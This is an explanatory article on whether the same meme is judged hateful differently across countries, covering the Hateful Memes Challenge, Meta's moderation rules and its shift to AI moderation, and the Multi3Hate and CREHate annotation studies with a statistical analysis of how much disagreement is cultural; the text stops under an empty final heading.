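# Whether the same meme can be hateful in one culture and harmless in another, and what that means for moderation

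## What is a hateful meme, and how is one moderated?

A hateful meme is an image with short text that attacks or demeans people because of characteristics such as their religion, ethnicity or gender. Large social media platforms have rules against such memes and remove many of them, but people in different countries do not always agree on which memes are hateful.

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that passes from person to person, much as a gene passes from parent to child. *Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes* (Sharma, Alam and colleagues, 2022) uses the communication scholar Limor Shifman's narrower definition of an online meme as a group of digital items that share some content, form or stance, and that many users circulate, imitate or transform. In practice most memes are a picture, called the template, with words that a user puts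 on it, called the caption. Some websites let anyone type a new caption over a popular template, so the same picture can carry many unrelated jokes, most of them harmless.

A photograph of an empty library insults nobody, and neither does the sentence "People from Northtown love a good book" (the town is invented). But if the sentence is printed across the photograph, most readers will infer that nobody in Northtown reads, and perhaps that the people there are stupid. Researchers call content multimodal when its meaning depends on more than one medium, here image and text. Readers also need some background knowledge to infer the meaning. Someone who assumes that the library is empty because of a public holiday may see no insult.

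### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI, now part of Meta, built a test for machines around this property in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*. Their example is a compliment about how someone smells, which is mean over a picture of a skunk and harmless over a picture of roses. For each hateful meme in their collection, they looked for the smallest change of picture that would make it harmless, and the smallest change of text that would do the same. They called the resulting memes "benign confounders". For the Northtown meme, one confounder would be the same sentence over a crowded reading room, and another would be the empty library with the caption "Opens at nine". A program that has only learned to associate the word "Northtown" with insults will fail, because the word also appears in a harmless meme. So will a program that has only learned to associate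 empty libraries with insults. To get all three memes right, a program has to combine picture and text.

The team started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. They kept English-language memes and dropped those with slurs, since a slur is hateful without any picture. Annotators (people who label content) then rebuilt the remaining memes with licensed stock photographs. The final collection had 10,000 memes. Half of the memes in the test portion were hateful, so random guessing would score 50%. The best model scored about 69%, a model that saw only the text scored about 63%, and human annotators scored 84.7%.

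A public competition followed and drew 3,173 participants, according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-placed entry. Sharma and colleagues report that the winners combined several existing image-and-text models. These scores are now out of date, and platforms have since adopted a different kind of model. Kiela and colleagues' design still matters here, partly because it varied the picture and the text but kept the audience more or less constant. The memes came from American groups, and every annotator applied one definition of hate speech.

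### Two definitions of hate speech

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition that covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group on the basis of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or any "other identity factor". The United Nations lists memes among the forms hate speech can take. The definition excludes criticism of states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith, so it treats mocking a doctrine differently from mocking the people who believe it. It has no legal force. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, but it prohibits incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, which is a narrower category.

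Parts of this are fairly easy to apply. Two readers will usually agree on whether a meme is about a nationality. "Pejorative" and "discriminatory" are harder. The United Nations explains the first as prejudiced, contemptuous or demeaning and the second as biased, bigoted or intolerant, but applying those words also takes judgement. Whether the library joke is contemptuous or ordinary teasing between neighbouring towns depends on how people usually talk about Northtown and what has happened to its residents in the past, and the meme itself contains neither fact.

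Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the company's current rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is much more specific. It bans "direct attacks" on people based on race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. The rule covers attacks "in written or visual form" and lists them in two tiers. The more severe tier includes comparisons with animals or pathogens, claims that a group are violent criminals, slurs, mockery of hate crime victims, and stereotypes historically linked to intimidation or violence. The second tier includes insults, such as claims that a group is stupid, and calls for exclusion.

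Under this rule the Northtown meme would probably stay up, since a home town is not on the list. If the caption named a nationality instead, the meme would fall under the second tier, provided that whoever applied the rule accepted that an empty library amounts to an allegation of stupidity, and a direct one. (Kiela and colleagues had written "direct or indirect attack" into their definition, which suits memes better.)

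Meta's rule is also narrower than the United Nations definition in places where the wording is clear. It protects migrants and refugees only from the more severe tier of attacks and permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, which many readers would call demeaning.

Applying the longer text still requires judgement. Meta forbids comparisons with animals that are "culturally perceived as inferior" and gives some examples, but does not specify which culture's view applies to other animals. It treats certain words as stand-ins for a protected group "based on local nuance". It also allows content that would otherwise break the rule if it is meant to satirise the hateful element, so someone has to work out what the author was mocking.

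### From the rule to the appeal

If a user posts the nationality version of the library meme on Facebook, a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) may examine it first. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech. A separate system then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. The models learn from the reviewers' decisions.

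This technology is very good at finding copies of something Meta has already judged, but near-copies are harder. Meta gives the example of a misleading image whose headline becomes accurate when someone changes two words, though the picture looks almost the same. Memes raise this problem constantly because a meme template is one picture used with many captions.

A classifier can flag harmless content as hateful (a false positive) or miss hateful content (a false negative). Classifiers typically produce a score, and the platform acts on content that scores above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also removes more harmless jokes.

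Hateful content is rare, which makes this trade-off worse. If 1,000 of a million memes are hateful, and a classifier is right about 95% of the hateful ones and 95% of the harmless ones, it will flag 950 hateful memes and 49,950 harmless ones. About 98% of the memes it flags will be harmless. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why a platform might want to check flagged memes again before deleting them.

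Since January 2025 Meta has searched less actively for hateful content and relied more on user reports, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. The library meme might therefore stay up until someone reports it. If Meta's technology can analyse the post, it may then settle the report without a person looking at it.

If the meme reaches a human reviewer, it arrives in a queue. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers who judge posts one by one. Unclear cases go to teams with the right language and subject expertise, then to policy specialists if necessary. Meta sometimes gives reviewers extra information about a word, since the same slur can be an attack from one speaker and a form of self-empowerment from another, and the post alone may not show which it is.

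Users can usually appeal when Meta removes their memes, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts the posts that the company restores after finding that it removed them wrongly. The last stage, which very few posts reach, is the Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that reviews the company's content decisions. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, of a local politician in the United Kingdom. The Board found that the video contained hate speech against refugees, so in its judgment Meta's decision was a false negative.

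### Vision-language models

The middle of this process is changing quickly. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside companies' moderators and more on tools built on large language models, which are AI systems that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce text in reply. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, such models had taken over half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers by mid-2026, and Meta planned to give them nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

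To judge a meme, a model has to process the picture as well as the words. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Typically, one part of the model turns the image into lists of numbers, which the language part processes alongside the words to write an answer piece by piece. Kiela and colleagues had to train their older classifiers on thousands of labelled memes, and those classifiers gave a verdict without a reason. With a VLM, a moderator can supply the written rule and the meme, ask in ordinary language whether the meme breaks the rule, and ask for an explanation.

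Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company's new AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered around 80 languages, and that they handle regional slang and cultural nuance better. People still write the rules and make the highest-stakes decisions. The early results published with these claims concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and include no figure for hateful conduct. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) welcomes the possible gains, including better moderation in languages with little training data, but warns that large language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, all of which are common in memes.

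Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's moderation systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since the average over all content can improve while results for, say, Hindi memes get worse. A more basic difficulty is that Meta can't count mistakes without knowing the right answer for each post.

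### Where the right answers come from

In research collections, annotators label the memes. Kiela and colleagues used an annotation company whose staff had four hours of training on the definition of hate speech, followed by three trial rounds with feedback. The annotators rated each meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unsure. The team took the majority's rating when the annotators broadly agreed. When they were closely divided, for example two against three, an expert decided, and if the experts disagreed too, the team discarded the meme. The remaining labels were used both to train the models and to score their answers.

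The annotators agreed only moderately. The team measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If p<sub>o</sub> is the share of memes on which two annotators agree and p<sub>e</sub> the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

A kappa of 1 means that annotators agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kiela and colleagues obtained 0.684. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, two annotators would have agreed on about 84% of memes.

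The 84.7% score for humans should be read in the same way, as the rate at which new annotators matched labels the team had already fixed. The test counted any other reading of a meme as an error. That is reasonable if the dissenting annotator was tired or had misunderstood the definition, but much less reasonable if she recognised a reference the others missed or lacked a stereotype they all shared. A vote cannot distinguish these cases, and a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous one. Discarding the memes on which even experts disagreed makes the test cleaner, but it also removes some of the memes a moderator would find hardest.

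A later project, *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024), kept more of the disagreement by recording a separate verdict for each of five national groups. Annotators read the United Nations definition of hate speech, with examples in their own language, and marked each meme as hate speech, not hate speech or "I don't know". Each group gave at least five answers per meme, and more people were asked when there was a tie. The answer that most annotators in a group gave is that group's majority label, so each meme has five majority labels, one per country, and these do not always match. Annotators within each country were also far from unanimous. The groups scored between 0.39 and 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement.

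## Do people in different countries disagree about the same meme?

People in different countries often disagree about whether the same meme is hateful. American and Indian annotators gave opposite majority labels to about a third of the memes in Multi3Hate. Even the American and German majorities, which agreed most often, differed on more than a fifth. The meaning of these figures depends on which memes Bui and colleagues chose and whom they asked.

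### Building the collection

The team wanted to show people in five countries the same memes in their own languages, so they needed memes whose words they could replace without changing the picture. They found them on a meme-making website that puts captions at the top or bottom of the template.

Next they picked five categories in which they expected culture to matter (religion, nationality, ethnicity, LGBTQ+ and political issues) and divided these into 15 topics. The nationality topics, for example, were the annotators' own five countries, and the political ones were feminism and law enforcement. For each topic the team searched the template names for a keyword such as "german" and kept the three matching templates with the most captions, for a total of 45.

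The team kept only English captions that depended on the picture for their meaning. They also excluded wordplay, because puns rarely work in translation. If German annotators called a translated pun harmless, it would be unclear whether the reason was German culture or a joke lost in translation. This left 450 captions, an average of ten per template.

Google's translation software first translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Two native speakers of each language, also fluent in English, checked and corrected the translations in two rounds. The team then printed each translation on the original picture, so an annotator in India saw the same image as one in the United States, but with the caption in Hindi.

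Before the main survey, the team divided the memes among the five countries, collected two labels per meme, and used the results to choose a final 300 with a more even mix of hateful and harmless memes. This makes the collection more useful for testing, but its percentages don't describe an ordinary social media feed. Many of the memes people share are about things like work or cats, which annotators everywhere would presumably call harmless. The study measures disagreement about memes on touchy subjects, which are roughly the ones a moderator would have to think about.

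The 445 annotators were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to be nationals of the country they represented, speak its language natively, have spent most of their lives there and still live there. They also had to identify with only one culture. When the team ran out of candidates for India and China, it relaxed the rule about current residence. These conditions exclude many migrants and people who grew up between two cultures, so the five groups may differ from each other more than the five populations do. But people who sign up to an international survey website may be more alike than their compatriots are, which would have the opposite effect.

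With at least five labels per meme from each country, the results rest on at least 7,500 individual answers.

### What the five groups decided

The American group labelled 51% of the memes as hate speech, the Mexican group 55%, the German group 59%, the Indian group 60% and the Chinese group 63%. The gap between the American and Chinese groups is about 36 of the 300 memes.

The figures for pairwise agreement, the share of memes on which two countries' majority labels match, show that differences in strictness alone don't explain the disagreement between countries. If they did, every meme that the Americans found hateful would also be hateful in the other four countries, and a platform could deal with the differences by lowering its threshold in the stricter ones.

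The Indian and American groups disagreed on 33% of the memes, and India's share of hateful memes was nine percentage points higher. So about 21% of the memes (roughly 63) were hateful to the Indian group and harmless to the American one, and about 12% (roughly 36) were the reverse (21 + 12 = 33, and 21 − 12 = 9). If the Indian group had been stricter but otherwise identical, the two groups would have disagreed on only 9% of the memes.

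The released data include memes that the national groups labelled differently. A template named after Jesus Christ has the caption "yolo? never heard of it". ("Yolo" is slang for "you only live once", and the joke is presumably that Jesus rose from the dead.) The Indian and Chinese groups labelled this meme hateful, while the American, German and Mexican groups did not. Another template is called "Mexicanotriste", or "sad Mexican", and one of its captions is about doing manual labour and being reminded of "you". The American and Chinese groups labelled that meme hateful, but the Indian, German and Mexican groups did not.

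Across the five countries, each pair agreed on an average of 74% of the memes. Two groups that each labelled about half of the memes hateful at random would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.56 for the United States and Germany, which agreed on 78% of the memes, and only about 0.34 for the United States and India, which agreed on 67%.

Germany was in all three of the pairs that agreed most, with the United States, Mexico and China, so the countries do not divide neatly into Western and non-Western groups. But Germany and India agreed almost as rarely as the United States and India did.

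All five countries gave the same label to 44% of the memes. On 30% one country dissented, and on the remaining 26% the countries split three to two. There is a good deal of shared judgement here, since five groups labelling at random would have been unanimous on only about 8%. One of the three-to-two splits is a meme on a template called "American Pride Eagle", whose caption boasts of having taken "your language" and improved it. The American, Mexican and Chinese groups labelled it hateful, and the German and Indian groups did not. (The joke is presumably aimed at the British, who were not among the annotators.)

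These three shares do not quite fit the 74% average. Five countries form ten pairs. When all five agree on a meme, all ten pairs match. When one country dissents, six pairs match, and when the countries split three to two, only four do. Average agreement should therefore be

0.44 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.4 = 0.724

or about 72%. Rounding explains only a small part of the gap. Bui and colleagues give the same figures in both the first version of the paper and the published one, and it is unclear which of them is off. The difference is too small to change the overall picture, and "a little under three quarters" is a safe summary.

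A disagreement between two majority labels can also be slight. If three of five American annotators call a meme hateful and two of five Indian annotators do, the countries are counted as disagreeing completely, even though they differ by only one answer. Since annotators within each country were often divided, some mismatches would appear even if the countries did not differ at all. But chance is unlikely to explain all the disagreement, because the five countries agreed with each other less than randomly mixed groups of the same annotators did.

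### Which subjects divided them most

Agreement varied with the subject of the meme, as Bui and colleagues found when they calculated it separately for each category:

| Category | Average agreement | Highest pair | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78% | US and Germany, 83% | US and India, 74% |
| Ethnicity | 77% | US and Germany, 81% | US and India, 70% |
| Political issues | 75% | US and Germany, 77% | US and China, 61% |
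| Nationality | 69% | US and Germany, 72% | US and India, 62% |
| LGBTQ+ | 61% | US and Germany, 73% | US and China, 42% |

Agreement may be highest on religion partly because the collection covers only Christianity, Islam and Judaism. It has no memes about Hinduism or Buddhism, so the Indian and Chinese groups were mostly judging jokes about religions that are minorities in their countries. Memes about Hindu gods might have produced much lower agreement between India and the rest.

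The nationality memes, by contrast, are about the annotators' own countries. For each meme, one group judged a joke about itself and the other four judged a joke about someone else, which might be why agreement was lower. The category average combines these two situations, so it doesn't show whether people judge jokes about their own country more harshly or more leniently. The "sad Mexican" meme is weak evidence that they are more lenient, since it is only one meme.

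The 42% agreement between the United States and China on LGBTQ+ memes is the most striking figure in the table, but it has the weakest support. It rests on 19 memes made from the same three templates. All of them are about transgender people, so "LGBTQ+" is too broad a label. The two countries agreed on 8 of the 19, and a different verdict on a single meme would have moved the figure by about five percentage points. Even if the memes were a random sample of all such memes, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 64%. People in the two countries plausibly judge jokes about transgender people very differently, but this study is weak evidence that they do.

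The other four categories share the remaining 281 memes, so their results are more reliable. The United States and China had low agreement on political issues. Although the Chinese group labelled more memes hateful than any other group, it did not label some memes about feminism hateful, including two that all the other groups did. One mocks a woman who refuses to go into the kitchen and then needs help opening a jar, and the other mocks women for shouting about "privilege" when they lose an argument.

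### The same question in one language

The American annotators read the original captions, and everyone else read translations. Even a careful translation can be slightly harsher or milder than the original, so some of the disagreement might come from the translations. An earlier study avoids this problem because all its annotators read the same English text.

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to judge whether 1,580 social media posts were hateful. Their dataset, CREHate, contains no pictures. Bui and colleagues later borrowed much of its method, including the United Nations definition of hate speech and the five labels per country.

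Of the posts, 980 came from an existing collection that mostly reflects North American concerns. The team gathered the other 600 posts, 150 each from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa. They asked local people which groups were common targets of hatred and what hateful words people used for them. Then they searched for those words on Reddit and in the comments under local news channels' YouTube videos. In total, 1,061 annotators labelled the posts.

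The five countries share a language, but all five agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Four agreed on a further 25.5%. On average, two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom. In eight of the ten pairs, one country was significantly more likely than the other to call a post hateful.

One reason people disagree is that they can understand every word of a post and still miss what it implies. For example, one racist joke in the dataset is about planting trees in Harlem and does not mention race. Readers will recognise it as an attack on Black people only if they know that Harlem is a historically Black district of New York. The South African group labelled the joke harmless, and the other four groups labelled it hateful.

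The countries generally disagreed more about posts on local subjects. They agreed on 80.5% of the older, mostly American posts and 76.2% of the posts the team gathered locally. For the Australian posts, agreement was only 72.9%. This is probably because American culture is so widely known abroad. An annotator in Singapore has likely seen many American arguments about race, whereas few Americans will know the slurs Australians use for Lebanese or Aboriginal people.

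Lee and colleagues also compared how often each pair of countries agreed with an index of the cultural distance between them. The greater the distance, the less they agreed, with a correlation of −0.66. That fits the idea that culture is behind the differences, but the ten pairs come from only five countries, so they are not independent observations. Singapore, whose labels tended to be the most unusual, is in four of them.

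Lee and colleagues also recruited their Singaporean annotators through a different service, Tictag, while using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Americans and Prolific for everyone else. They acknowledge that these services attract different kinds of people. Some of what looks like a Singaporean view of hate speech may therefore reflect who uses Tictag. Bui and colleagues avoided this problem by using Prolific for all five countries.

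Two teams, using different material and mostly different countries, both found that for most pairs of countries, the national groups gave opposite verdicts on between a fifth and a third of the items. Average agreement was about five percentage points lower in the dataset that involved pictures and translation, but this gap can't be attributed to those two factors because the subjects also differed and only the United States was in both studies.

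### Newer evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the Multi3Hate experiment with new memes. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a large collection of Arabic memes, still cites the 74% and 67% figures as evidence that countries disagree. Other recent work helps interpret those figures, though.

All the captions in Multi3Hate began in English, on templates that were popular with people writing in English. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) argues that relying on English data limits what studies can show about different cultures. It instead uses native memes, which are made within each of the six language communities it studies. It tests AI models, so it does not show how often people in several countries disagree about the same native meme. Lee and colleagues found that local posts divided countries more than American posts did, which suggests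 that people would disagree more about native memes than about those in Multi3Hate.

Annotators in other countries may also not have understood the memes. *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Chinese readers understood American memes. The team asked 100 people in the United States to contribute ten memes each, explain them, and guess how someone from another culture might misunderstand them. After the team removed poor entries and memes that other Americans did not consider culturally significant, 621 remained.

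Sixty-three Chinese participants then took a multiple-choice test, with two people judging each meme. The options were the American explanation, the misunderstanding that the American contributor had predicted, and another wrong explanation written by the AI model GPT-4. Participants chose the right explanation 58.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They chose GPT-4's wrong answer more often (24.0%) than the predicted misunderstanding (17.1%), so the contributors were not especially good at predicting how their memes would confuse people.

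The participants also said whether each meme was positive, negative or neutral. Their answers matched the American label only 45.0% of the time. Even among the American annotators, an average of about 66% gave the most common answer for a meme, and that figure slightly overstates their agreement because each annotator's own vote helped decide the most common answer.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to missing cultural knowledge, but the evidence for this is mixed. When judging whether a meme was positive, negative or neutral, the Chinese participants were right less often for memes that required knowledge of American culture (43.5%) than for memes that required only general knowledge (53.0%). But they chose the right explanation slightly more often for the cultural memes (59.7% versus 54.0%), though this difference could be due to chance.

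The study did not measure whether any meme was hateful, and Americans had labelled only 27 of the 621 memes as offensive. Even so, it suggests a problem in interpreting the Multi3Hate results. When a Chinese annotator marks an American meme as harmless, she may have understood the insult and found it acceptable, or she may have missed it. She may also mark a meme as hateful because she sees an insult that its author never intended. All three produce disagreement between countries, but a moderator would want to treat them differently. Explaining the reference might change her verdict if she had missed the insult, but not if she had understood it.

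Training might reduce some of the disagreement too. Kmainasi and colleagues had three native Arabic speakers label memes using detailed guidelines, after several rounds of training. The guidelines covered some awkward cases, such as attacks on terrorist organisations and rudeness not aimed at a protected group, neither of which counted as hate speech. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful. Annotators within each Multi3Hate country, who worked from a general definition, scored below 0.5 on a similar scale.

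The comparison is rough, because the memes were different and it is easier to get three trained colleagues to agree than dozens of strangers. Still, it suggests that a good part of the disagreement among untrained annotators comes from uncertainty about where to draw the line, which a more exact rule can settle. Kmainasi and colleagues did not compare annotators from different countries, so their result doesn't show that people in different countries would agree if they had the same training. Even three people who apply one rule consistently may privately disagree about the memes as much as anyone else.

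## How much of the disagreement is cultural?

Probably less than half of the disagreement between countries in Multi3Hate is cultural. Each national group had only five annotators, and two groups of five from the same town could easily reach opposite verdicts on a divisive meme. When Bui and colleagues randomly mixed annotators from all five countries, the mixed groups still disagreed on 21% of the memes, compared with an average of 26% for the national groups. Nationality makes a difference, but much of the disagreement would exist anyway.

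### Two groups from one culture

Suppose that 60% of the people in a country would call a certain meme hateful. A researcher picks five of them at random and takes the majority's answer. The chance that at least three of the five call it hateful is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683

The first term is the chance of exactly three hateful votes (there are ten ways to choose the three people), the second is the chance of four, and the third is the chance of five. If the researcher then picks another five people from the same country, the two majority labels match when both groups say "hateful" or both say "harmless":

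0.683² + 0.317² ≈ 0.567

So two groups with exactly the same culture would agree only about 57% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Agreement rises quickly as opinion becomes less divided:

| People who would call the meme hateful | Chance of a "hateful" majority | Chance that two groups agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 57% |
| 70% | 84% | 73% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |
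| 90% | 99% | 98% |

If a collection contained only memes like the one in the 60% row, any two groups would disagree often enough to seem to come from different cultures, but they would almost always agree about memes like the one in the 90% row. A researcher therefore needs to know how much two groups would disagree about the collection being studied if nationality made no difference.

### Random groups in Multi3Hate

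Bui and colleagues estimated how much of the disagreement is cultural by shuffling answers across countries. For each meme, they pooled the answers from all five countries, drew two random groups of five answers and compared the groups' majority labels. They calculated the overall agreement across all 300 memes and repeated the process 30,000 times. The random groups agreed on 79% of the memes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, so about 95% of the shuffles would fall between 75% and 83%.

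Pairs of countries agree on 74% of the memes on average, which is five points, or 2.7 standard deviations, below the random groups. The United States and India agree on 67%, which is 12 points, or almost six standard deviations, below the random groups, and Germany and India are nearly as far below. Gaps that large would hardly ever occur by chance if nationality were irrelevant. Random groups would disagree on about 63 of the 300 memes, while the American and Indian groups disagreed on nearly 100.

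Three pairs of countries did not differ significantly from the random groups: Germany and Mexico, the United States and Germany, and Germany and China. Ordinary variation between people could account for all the disagreement in these pairs. These results don't show that Americans and Germans judge memes alike, partly because 300 memes are too few to detect a small difference, and partly because the random groups are not an ideal comparison.

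Lee and colleagues ran the same test on their English-language posts. Their random groups agreed on 81% of the posts, but Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7%, more than three standard deviations higher. Two countries can agree more often than random groups do because each random group includes people from all the countries, so cultural differences make the random groups disagree too.

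Suppose that 80% of Indians and 20% of Americans would call a meme hateful. Two groups from the same country would agree 89% of the time, while an Indian group and an American group would agree only 11% of the time. Two groups drawn from an even mixture of Indians and Americans would agree 50% of the time, because the mixture is evenly split. It is better to compare the 11% with the 89%, because comparing it with the 50% makes nationality look less important than it is.

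The error can also go the other way. If 90% of Indians and 70% of Americans would call a meme hateful, mixed groups would agree slightly more often (89%) than same-country groups (86% on average). But this effect is smaller, and Lee and colleagues' result suggests the first effect matters more.

Bui and colleagues generally had five annotators per country for each meme, so they could not easily compare two groups of five from the same country. Their alpha scores, which measure how well annotators within each country agreed, ranged from 0.39 to 0.47. If the share of people who find a meme hateful follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions) across memes, these scores imply that two groups from the same country would agree on roughly 81% to 84% of the memes.

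On that estimate, the average pair of countries falls short by about seven to ten points, instead of five. Nationality would account for about a third of the average disagreement and nearly half of the disagreement between the United States and India. With the mixed groups as the baseline, those shares fall to about a fifth and just over a third. The true figures could lie outside these ranges, but ordinary differences between people probably explain a large part of the disagreement.

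The standard deviation of 1.9 points is probably also too small. Each annotator judged a fixed batch of memes (about 17 on average), so one unusually strict person could affect a whole batch. The shuffles drew new groups for every meme, which scattered that person's answers and made the random groups vary less than real groups do. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), a method for analysing disagreement between groups of annotators, avoids this problem by shuffling people's nationalities, ages or genders while keeping each person's answers together. The American–Indian gap would probably pass such a test, since the standard deviation would have to triple before the gap fell within two standard deviations, but some of the smaller gaps might not.

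### Why did Indians and Americans disagree?

Bui and colleagues showed seven people who spoke both Hindi and English the memes on which the Indian and American groups had disagreed, and asked them to explain the difference in their own words. Each person came from one of the two countries, lived in the other, and identified with both cultures. One researcher reduced the explanations to 37 keywords, a hired annotator assigned the keywords independently, and the team grouped them into six themes.

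Sensitivity around minority groups and differences in social norms together made up 53.6% of the explanations. On minorities, one participant wrote that Americans could take a meme as mocking an immigrant or a person of colour, but that brown people are not a marginalised group in India. On social norms, a participant explained that Americans expect parents to follow society's rules about how to treat children, but that an Indian father heads the family and may discipline them, so the meme would insult him.

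Historical and political context, together with stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries, made up another 31%. One participant said the Cold War has made it acceptable for Americans to condemn Chinese communism as completely evil, and that India has no such legacy. Another said a meme relied on a stereotype about Asians that is offensive in the United States and does not exist in India.

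Ambiguity accounted for 10.3%. One participant noted that a meme was about interviewers, who are not a protected minority, and would have called it harmless in both countries. Language errors made up the remaining 5.2%. In one case, the participant felt the Hindi translation could be read differently from the original.

Bui and colleagues conclude that culture explains most of the disagreement, since the first four themes add up to 84.6% of the disagreements. This is hard to reconcile with their shuffling test, in which random groups disagreed about two-thirds as often as the American and Indian groups did. Even groups from the same country would probably have disagreed about half as often as those two groups, yet the participants attributed only about 15% of the disagreements to ambiguity or language.

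The way the team framed the question is a likely reason. Someone who has to explain why Indians and Americans disagreed about a meme will think of the many differences between the two countries, and may well find a convincing one even if the countries differed by a single vote. A useful check would have been to include some memes on which the two countries had agreed, present them as disagreements, and see how often the participants explained those too.

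Seven people is also a small sample, and people who have moved between two countries have probably thought about the differences more than most. Their explanations are good evidence that certain kinds of cultural difference exist, but the percentages could easily change with seven other people.

The percentages also depend on the list of themes. In Lee and colleagues' study, two of the researchers used an existing list of reasons why annotators disagree to sort 400 of the 692 posts on which annotators from the five countries had disagreed. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, most often annotators' personal bias on divisive topics. Their list had no category for social norms or history. A joke like the one about trees in Harlem might count as sarcasm or missing context under their scheme, and as a stereotype unknown abroad under Bui and colleagues'.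 The two studies' findings about the causes therefore differ less than they seem to.

### Age, education and politics

National groups may disagree for reasons other than culture. In Multi3Hate, the groups of annotators also differed in age, education and politics. Only 29% of the American annotators were in their twenties, compared with 60% or more in each of the other four countries. About 54% of the Americans had a university degree, compared with 94% of the Indians and 93% of the Chinese. The share who described themselves as liberal or moderately liberal ranged from 31% in China to 70% in Germany, although "liberal" may not mean the same thing in both countries.

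Bui and colleagues did not adjust for any of this, and some of it probably matters. Lee and colleagues found that annotators' labels varied significantly with education, race and gender as well as country. But the pattern of agreement in Multi3Hate doesn't fit an explanation based on age and education. The Indian and Chinese annotators were similar in both respects but agreed significantly less often than random groups did. The American and German annotators agreed more often than any other pair, even though they differed greatly in age.

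Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) checked some of these factors directly in a much larger study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They asked 4,309 people from 21 countries to rate how offensive English social media comments were, and grouped the countries into eight regions, such as Latin America, Western Europe and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The regional differences remained when they controlled for age, gender or self-rated socioeconomic status. They did not control for politics, and they studied offensiveness, which is broader than hate speech. Still, their results make it less likely that the differences in Multi3Hate come only from who happened to sign up.

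Half of the participants also received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. The regions differed somewhat less among these people, but the differences were still significant. Several rounds of training on detailed guidelines might reduce them more than a short definition did.

### The choice of memes

The memes in Multi3Hate came from an English-language website, and Bui and colleagues took the political topics from a list of cultural issues in the 2024 American election. They searched for templates about Hinduism and Buddhism but did not find enough with the required number of captions. As a result, the Indian and Chinese annotators mostly judged foreign memes on topics that people from other countries had chosen.

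Translation is probably a minor problem. It accounted for only about 5% of the explanations from the seven bilingual participants, and Lee and colleagues found plenty of disagreement without translating anything. Unfamiliar references are harder to rule out, because people may not notice when they have missed something. In *D3CODE*, a second analysis of the 21-country ratings, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) counted how often participants chose the answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it for about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. People in Vietnam or Ghana probably didn't understand American internet arguments better than Americans and Canadians did. They may have been less willing to admit confusion, or may have understood the words but missed a further meaning.

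An Indian annotator who calls a joke harmless may not know the stereotype behind it, like the Chinese participants in MemeBridge. The 84.6% includes both such gaps in knowledge and differences in values, such as whether a father may discipline his children, because the bilingual participants' explanations include both.

Bui and colleagues deliberately kept contested memes, but this probably did not inflate disagreement much. They chose the final 300 so that 40% had two hateful labels from the trial round, 40% had two harmless ones and 20% had one of each. That 20% is not especially high compared with the main survey, where the alpha scores imply that two annotators from the same country disagreed a little over a quarter of the time.

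The random groups judged the same memes as the national groups. Contested memes would lower agreement in both, so they can explain why agreement was only 79% or 74%, but not easily the gap between the two figures.

### Countries and cultures

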